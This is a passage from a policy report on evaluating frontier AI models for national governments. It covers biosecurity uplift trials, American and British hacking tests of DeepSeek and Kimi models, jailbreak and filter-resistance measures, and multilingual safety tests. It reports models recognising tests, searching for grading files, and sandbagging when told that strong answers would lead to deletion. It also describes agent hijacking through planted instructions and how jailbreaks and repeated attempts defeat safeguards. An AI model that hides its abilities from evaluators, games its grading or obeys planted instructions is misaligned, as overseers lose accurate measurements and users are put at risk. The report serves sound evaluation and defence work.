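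| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts; attack plans in four weapon domains | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Experts judged the plans; nobody carried them out |
| Reflection AI | 20 people without a science background; a five-hour plan for recreating a dangerous virus | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Not significant; one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points |

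The laboratory trial is the strongest evidence that models in mid-2025 did not give novices the abilities of virologists. Hong and colleagues assigned participants at random, hid the assignments from those who judged the samples, and registered their main measure in advance. They also gave the participants models without the usual safety classifiers. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

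The trial can't rule out a real effect, though. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. A model that gets more people past the early stages may matter if some of them carry on for longer than eight weeks.

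The models' effect was much larger on the computer tasks than in the laboratory trial, which may be because a model can do much of a written problem itself but can't carry out physical lab work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work.

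Zhang and colleagues' trial also had weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions, and a few participants found some of the test questions online. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, accuracy more than doubled at the bottom of the estimated range, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

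The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. This would be bad news for governments, since there are many such people and most trials exclude them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but they could check only the cell-growing task, and nearly all their participants were beginners.

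### How the decision rule shapes the result

Gupta and colleagues fixed their standard for "material uplift" before they collected any data. The model had to improve at least one score by 10% of the scale, and the improvement had to be unlikely to result from chance. It had to do this both for people who planned with it from the start and for others who used it to improve plans they had written without it.

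Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's teaching as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases they judged and 68% of the radiological ones, compared with 19% in biology. Expert-level explanations therefore did not always lead to much better plans, and testing only the explanations would have signaled a concern in all four domains.

The rule is strict, and a different rule could change the result. Under this one, a model that helped beginners start from nothing but added little to finished plans would pass. The test of improved plans also lacked a control group that revised without the model. Participants revised their plans with it on a second day, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

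Amazon then trained the model against the radiological misuse it had found and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result is useful for a hosted model, but the original finding would be the safer guide for an open-weight one.

Reflection's trial shows why the choice of baseline matters. It compared Beam with Kimi K3 and had no group without a model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That seems right for the typical participant, since eight of ten Kimi users and nine of ten Beam users scored zero. But one Kimi user scored 56 points, and without an internet-only group, nobody can tell whether that person would have scored as well without the model. A government worried about determined misuse should care more about such a person than about the average participant.

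### Low scores from weak elicitation

Some scores are low because of how people use the model. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them, even though much of the work depends on judging how cells look and everyone in the group had received four hours of training in using AI.

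Heavier use did not lead to more success at growing cells, so telling people to use the model more might not have helped. They may have needed to know what to ask, and better software built around a model could supply the right questions for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

If a foreign government has only two weeks and a few engineers to test a model, a low score may reflect the limited testing more than the model's limits. One way to check is to see whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

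### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might refuse more often or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Reflection's report provides some of the most recent evidence on test recognition and sandbagging.

Reflection used another model to count how often Beam wrote that it seemed to be in a test. On most of the company's safety tests, this happened about as often as on ordinary user requests, and much less often than with Inkling. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Reflection adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only weak evidence that Beam didn't recognise the tests.

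During the DNA design tasks, Beam also searched its computer for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers. Inkling did something similar. Neither found anything useful, and such searches were not associated with higher scores. But the searches show that current models sometimes pay attention to how they will be graded, even in a biology test.

To study sandbagging, Reflection told models that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. Beam gave deliberately wrong answers at a measurable rate, and a monitoring model detected this with high accuracy. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash rarely did it under the same conditions. The experiment shows that Beam can hide what it knows when given a reason, but not that it did so in its biology tests, where it was given no such reason.

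Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and read the model's reasoning for signs that it is failing on purpose. If they have the weights, they can also train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than the training should explain. To test how Beam behaves on its own, Reflection has gone further and let it run a real vending business in Reflection's New York office. Testers can't do the same for weapons, because they can't let the model take part in a real attack.

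### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that particular testers, with particular tools and a limited budget, did not get dangerous help from one version of a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. It adds that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst case. A failed test is firmer evidence because the testers have seen the dangerous ability.

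The result can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding, which can happen within days or weeks. The provider of a hosted model may change the model or its filters. Downloaded weights stay the same, but other people keep building better tools for them and publishing retrained versions, so a country that approved an open-weight model one year may need to test it again the next.

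Many passes are also relative to other models. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the test about dangerous human pathogens, but four others were within one percentage point. A government that already considers existing open models too dangerous would learn very little from a "Limited" rating.

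## What American and British tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models found

Since September 2025, the American and British governments have published tests of publicly downloadable Chinese models. CAISI has done most of them, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own, worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 in July 2026, and tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Both agencies paid far more attention to hacking than to any other kind of misuse, so the tests offer little to a country worried about biological weapons.

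### The first DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI started with DeepSeek's. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks, and the best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

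The security results matter most to a country whose companies want to build products on DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Because hijacking harms the agent's user, a government might accept the misuse risk of a DeepSeek model but still bar it from government offices.

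CAISI also measured political slant. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later test of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the slant depended heavily on language. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A receiving country would need to run this test in the languages its people speak.

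Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He also called relying on foreign AI dangerous, and for a third country, foreign AI includes American models.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI tested its hacking ability on two benchmarks, CVE-Bench, in which models attack known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles.

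| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

CAISI described the Kimi model as only modestly better than V3.1 at hacking. Their identical Cybench scores fit that description, but Kimi scored almost 14 percentage points higher on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites. A government worried about such attacks would have had reason to read the table as well as the summary.

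CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on rented cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on the benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored 32%, estimated from a subset, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

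In 2025, one American model matched DeepSeek V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average, but by 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### How CAISI's capability scale works

The eight-month figure comes from a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. CAISI borrowed the method from school testing, where statisticians estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, both in points, the chance that the model solves the task is

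p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each 400-point gap between two models means a tenfold difference in their odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing).

A tenfold difference in odds usually means a much smaller difference in probability. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10 and solves the task about 9% of the time. If the task is easier and the stronger model solves it 90% of the time, the weaker one solves it 47% of the time. The probability falls almost tenfold only on tasks that are hard for both models, for instance from 10% to about 1%.

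V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a gap of 460 points, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so V4 Pro should solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. This estimate assumes that a single number can summarize a model's ability and that a given gap changes the odds equally on every task. A model that is good at attacking websites but poor at attacking browsers violates both assumptions. The V4 Pro score also combines hacking with mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning, so it is a poor measure of hacking ability alone.

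British tests of the same model support this. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. In a long simulated attack, V4 Pro got less far than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models overall, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

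A run of that simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although repeated attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the British institute published their joint findings on 23 July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at this, but well behind the best American models.

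The agencies measured exploit writing with ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around 41 known flaws in V8 (Lee and Brumley, 2026). V8 is the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and other browsers, and Google has hardened it heavily against attack. For each flaw, the model has to write code that exploits the unpatched version of V8. It doesn't have to discover the flaw, because it receives a short description, the source code and the patch that fixed it.

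ExploitBench gives credit for 16 achievements on five levels:

1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of V8.
2. It triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program.
3. It gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain an attack.
4. It reads or changes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes over the program and runs whatever code the attacker likes, which is called arbitrary code execution.

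A program grades each attempt. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program places a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it, so a model can't pass by merely claiming success.

K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none and earned all its points for steps short of full control. In Lee and Brumley's own tests two months earlier, Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Anthropic's Mythos 5, had reached full control on 18.

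The second test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to attack from start to finish. The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with initial access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which the British institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It must scout the network, break into a web application, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, compromise the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy out protected data.

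On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 was probably less than halfway through the work at step 17, because later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, as the technology news site TechInformed points out. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

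K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, is right about ability, but a criminal who couldn't get past the American safeguards might still have got more help from K3.

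### What one success in ten can mean

Ten attempts are too few to establish how often K3 would complete the range. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. At the lower rate, K3 would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and at the higher rate it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding once or not at all.

The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and that K3 had the same chance of success each time. It applies only to this network, with these tools and this budget, so it can't be applied to a real company's computers.

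In earlier tests, the best two closed models completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. If K3 were as good as the model with seven successes, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the model with six, it would arise about 6% of the time. K3 was therefore probably worse, but the completion counts alone are not overwhelming evidence. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench results strengthen the case.

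Zero out of 41 is a more precise estimate than one out of ten. If the 41 flaws are a random sample of similar ones, a 95% interval for K3's rate of full control runs from zero to about 9%, far below the American average of 49%. But Lee and Brumley took all 41 from one unusually well-defended program, so K3 might do much better against ordinary business software.

If the true success rate were 10%, an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the attacker would need 230.

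### Objections to the K3 result

Both agencies may have underestimated K3 by limiting each attempt on the range to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A model that reasons at length uses these up sooner. When the British institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, their performance was still rising at the same limit, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute allowed 200 million tokens in its December tests. It also said that its setup for testing V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, because it had not tuned the elicitation to them.

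The tools around a model can also change the result. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same basic tools, then repeated the test with each developer's own command-line program. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 hijacked V8 with the basic tools but managed to run its own code only with OpenAI's program. Coaching during the task helped some models and hurt others. Lee and Brumley conclude that such aids mostly save time and money rather than supply missing ability. If that holds for K3, better tools might have produced a first success or two, but probably not 20.

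The selection of tests was also narrow. K3's place on the capability scale rests on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores draw on tests of several kinds of hacking. The agencies acknowledge this and report a wider margin of error for K3. They attribute the small selection to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without further detail. One plausible reason is that the weights were not yet out, so the agencies would have had to send any private test questions through someone else's servers, and the questions might not have stayed private. CAISI had avoided that problem with V4 Pro by running the model itself.

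Unlike real companies, The Last Ones has no defenders, and it doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms. Its builders also deliberately included a route to the target. The agencies list all these limits and therefore confined their conclusion to weakly defended networks. Contrary to the first two objections, this one suggests that K3 would be less dangerous in practice than on the range.

Another objection is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in selling American AI abroad. Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek made clear which result he welcomed. The published assessment also doesn't name the American models behind the averages, so a foreign government can't tell whether they include any it can buy. Brumley works at both Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, but it is hard to see what Bugcrowd would gain from a low score for K3.

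The best defence against suspicion of bias is that outsiders can repeat much of the work. ExploitBench's code is public and its scoring is automated. The British institute, which is not part of the Commerce Department, also put its name to the findings. After K3's weights came out, the commercial testing firm Irregular ran the model on its own machines and reached a similar ranking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the firm's set of multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 had no confirmed success in open-ended searches for flaws in real software, and the strongest closed models kept a clear lead.

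It is still unclear whether K3 behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. Anzen Research, an independent model auditor, found that K3 recognised tests almost every time. K3's attempts at the hacking tasks suggest it was trying, and recognising a test doesn't show that it held back. Still, the finding is a reason to treat K3's scores as a minimum estimate of its ability.

### The four days before the weights were due

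NIST posted the assessment at 8 a.m. Washington time on a Thursday, when it was already evening in Singapore. The weights were due by the following Monday, so a government there had one working day to react. Moonshot published them that Monday, 27 July.

No third country could have used this assessment to stop the release, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards. K3 had already been available as a hosted model for a week, with safeguards that allowed hacking, so publishing the weights mainly ended Moonshot's control over how people used it.

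Such a country could have judged how much K3 added to the danger it already faced. The right comparison for this is with GLM-5.2, which its criminals could already download, rather than with the American models. K3 got six steps further on the range than GLM-5.2 and scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. This increase was large enough to justify immediately warning small organisations with unpatched machines and nobody monitoring their networks. The warning would have taken few resources, and would have been worth giving even if K3's true completion rate turned out to be 1%.

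The case for banning K3 was weaker. A ban on domestic use would have done little to stop an attacker abroad. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the weights, at 1.5 terabytes, were too large for most people to run on their own equipment, so many misusers would have needed to rent computers or use a hosted service. A government could have asked domestic cloud companies whether they planned to offer K3 and how they would watch for abuse.

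A government with a skilled team could also have used the four days to check K3's zero on ExploitBench. The test files were public and K3 was available through Moonshot's service, so the team could have tried different tools or a larger budget on a few of the flaws. Finding a single case of full control would have been more informative than further debate about the average score.

The assessment did not include biology or chemistry tests, a study of what K3 could do after an attacker retrained it, or a hijacking test like the one CAISI had run on DeepSeek. A ministry considering K3 for use as an agent would have had to test for hijacking itself or wait.

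K3 once completed an attack on a small company network without human help, but it fell far short of taking full control of a well-defended browser. Whether it was too dangerous depended on which capability each government treated as the limit, and each would have needed to decide that beforehand.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than five months later

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Kimi model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. The American government had cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 in June. The British institute tested Mythos 5 with safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it.

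| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | The same attack from outside, with patched machines and one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; step 21 at best |
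| Zero Energy | A network with no known way in | None completed in 12 attempts | None completed in 12 attempts |

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed figures, which don't show that Kimi is better at hacking. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The test ranges still had no active defenders. The institute also did not test exploit writing, so it is unknown whether the new model can achieve the full control that K3 failed to reach on all 41 flaws.

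Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If failed attempts cost the same, each success on the first range cost about $140, including failures.

Only the British carried out the assessment. On 6 December, the most recent foreign model in NIST's list of CAISI news was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. By then, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

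Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of the institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If a country had judged K3 tolerable in July because it was far behind the American frontier, by November it would have faced a downloadable model that did as well on the British ranges as one of June's leading closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since completed Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

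## Testing whether a model's safeguards hold

The American and British institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards when they compared those models with Kimi K3. Testers leave the safeguards on and attack them to find out what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from a model. Their results apply only where the same safeguards are running, so a government first has to know which safeguards are running for its own users.

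### Which safeguards survive in each channel

Developers use four main layers of safeguards: trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and restricted access. The filters are often smaller AI models. Monitoring lets a provider close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse the model, and restricted access can mean offering a version with fewer safeguards only to organisations the developer has vetted.

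The table shows which layers remain in each channel, assuming that the developer has built all four.

| Safeguard | Provider's own app or programming interface | Cloud reseller | Product with the model inside | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the reseller hosts an altered open model | Yes, unless the product's maker has retrained the model | Yes, until someone removes them |
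| Input and output filters | Yes | Depends on the reseller's terms with the developer; for an open model, only the reseller's own | The developer's, if the product calls a hosted model; otherwise only the maker's own | No |
| Account monitoring | Yes | The reseller sees the accounts, but the developer may not | The maker sees its users; the developer may see only the maker | No |
| Restricted access | Yes | The reseller applies it | The maker decides who may use the product | No |

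Governments usually pay too little attention to the products built on a model. For example, if the model's provider sees all of a bank's customers as one account, it can't block the one customer who is misusing the bank's chatbot.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix the weaknesses they find, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025. Before release, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so attackers have less to unlock. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was discouraging. Closed models carry a similar risk if customers can fine-tune them, because fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

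### Counting refusals

The easiest way to measure safeguard strength is to calculate the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind on 1 December. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which counts for more, with the share of harmless ones it answers, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without outside filters, as a determined misuser would. But the index uses only common attack techniques, so a good score doesn't show that a model would withstand an expert.

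The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini.

The average success rate across attacks can mislead. If one attack works every time and 99 others never work, the average is 1%, but anyone who knows the working attack can bypass the safeguards every time.

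### Measuring the attacker's effort

AISI records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as strong only if the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By the time of its trends report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Breaking the safeguards of some models now takes much more effort. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first system's safeguards took 10 minutes to break using a publicly known weakness, while the second's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much work.

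Biology, however, is one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, puts the time needed to break a model's safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A country worried about fraud or hacking should therefore not accept a developer's biology result as evidence that safeguards in those areas hold. Nor should it assume that a more capable model is better protected, because general ability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack in the institute's data. The talk also puts open-weight models at 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

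In a 2026 test of GPT-5.5, AISI staff needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Evaluators can also measure an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks costing up to about $14,000 produced no universal jailbreak. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and breaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24.

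The $14,000 figure shows how far FAR.AI's own attacks got. The security company Penligent notes that, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documentation, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. AISI had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary attackers lack, so the two findings are compatible. A receiving country should probably plan for AISI's result if it is worried about a foreign intelligence service, and give FAR.AI's more weight if it is worried about petty criminals.

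All these figures measure the effort it takes the first person to find a jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort, as the 10-minute case shows.

Testing safeguards can be worthwhile even though experts eventually break every system. AISI argues that strong safeguards delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to patch systems or tighten controls on materials. That seems right for hosted models, but the delay ends when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. For hacking, this now takes only a few months.

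### How quickly the provider repairs a weakness

The third measure is how long it takes to produce a working fix after a weakness is reported. AISI's testers give their findings to the company. Davies told the New York Times that companies then "try to fix it, report something back to us" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026, reprinted in The Star).

Evaluators should check a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version, which customers were already using, kept the institute from checking how well the final safeguards held.

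Governments and developers also lack a common scale for how serious a weakness is. Without one, it is hard to write a repair deadline, because a trick that gets a model to help with one harmless exercise and a trick that gets it to answer every request about nerve agents would both count as jailbreaks. The dispute over the Fable 5 directive was partly about this. Anthropic has proposed a scale and invited criticism of it. It also runs a public programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

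### Why a filter that misses 1% may not be enough

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. On the same assumptions, Gray Swan's 1.4% success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra would mean at least one success in about 76% of runs of 100 attempts.

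Account monitoring limits the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of getting anything through before losing it, and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. If a new account takes a minute and a throwaway email address, the attacker is soon back to a 63% chance of success. If it takes a verified identity and a payment card, or if the provider recognises returning attackers, most people will give up long before 100 attempts.

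Monitoring helps even more against someone who needs many answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, getting ten separate answers would take about 1,000 attempts on average, or roughly 200 accounts at five attempts each. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same trick works for every later question and may leave no blocked requests for the provider to notice. Reviewing accounts afterward can still catch such a person, but only after they have the first answers.

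Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than calculated, and one who keeps repeating a question the filter recognises will succeed less often.

### What the joint multilingual tests found

National AI institutes have tested models together across languages three times. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran Llama 3.1 405B on a benchmark in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the exercise to practise joint testing, and it measured the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

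*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which Singapore led with eight other participants, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but testing in some languages used only part of it. Human reviewers decided whether each response was safe and relevant.

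On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results.

The gaps were larger for particular harms. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring below the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A government therefore can't estimate how well safeguards hold in its own language by subtracting a fixed margin from a developer's English score.

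The third exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the closed model did better in English.

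Those low pass rates combine two kinds of failure. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task, or if it refused or mishandled a harmless one. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translation errors in the simulated tools caused some of the failures in other languages. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents are hard to test than that their safeguards usually fail.

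Both safeguard exercises also checked whether an AI model could do the grading. In the second, the AI grader's verdicts differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu cases. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the AI grader accepted. In the tests of agents, the two AI graders' verdicts differed from the human graders' in 15–41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were too lenient in most languages, so a country that relies on automated grading will probably overestimate how well the safeguards work.

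### Local languages and the local version

The joint safeguard tests did not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and most existing tests for these weapons and for advanced hacking are in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, adds that developers rarely do safety training in other languages. When safeguards weaken outside English, it is often unclear whether the model or the filters are at fault. The forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers know which to fix.

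Tests of a model's safeguards must account for local conditions and laws as well as language. An answer that is nearly useless where laboratories strictly control biological materials may be a real help where anyone can buy them. Canadian testers wrote Cantonese prompts set in Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian rules, and some of the prompts then no longer described misuse.

The forum wants native speakers with expertise in weapons or hacking to write and grade the tests, and such people are scarce. Export controls may also stop an American developer from sharing its test questions with foreign officials, and translation services may leak them. A small country might do best to prepare a short private set of questions with a neighbour that shares its language.

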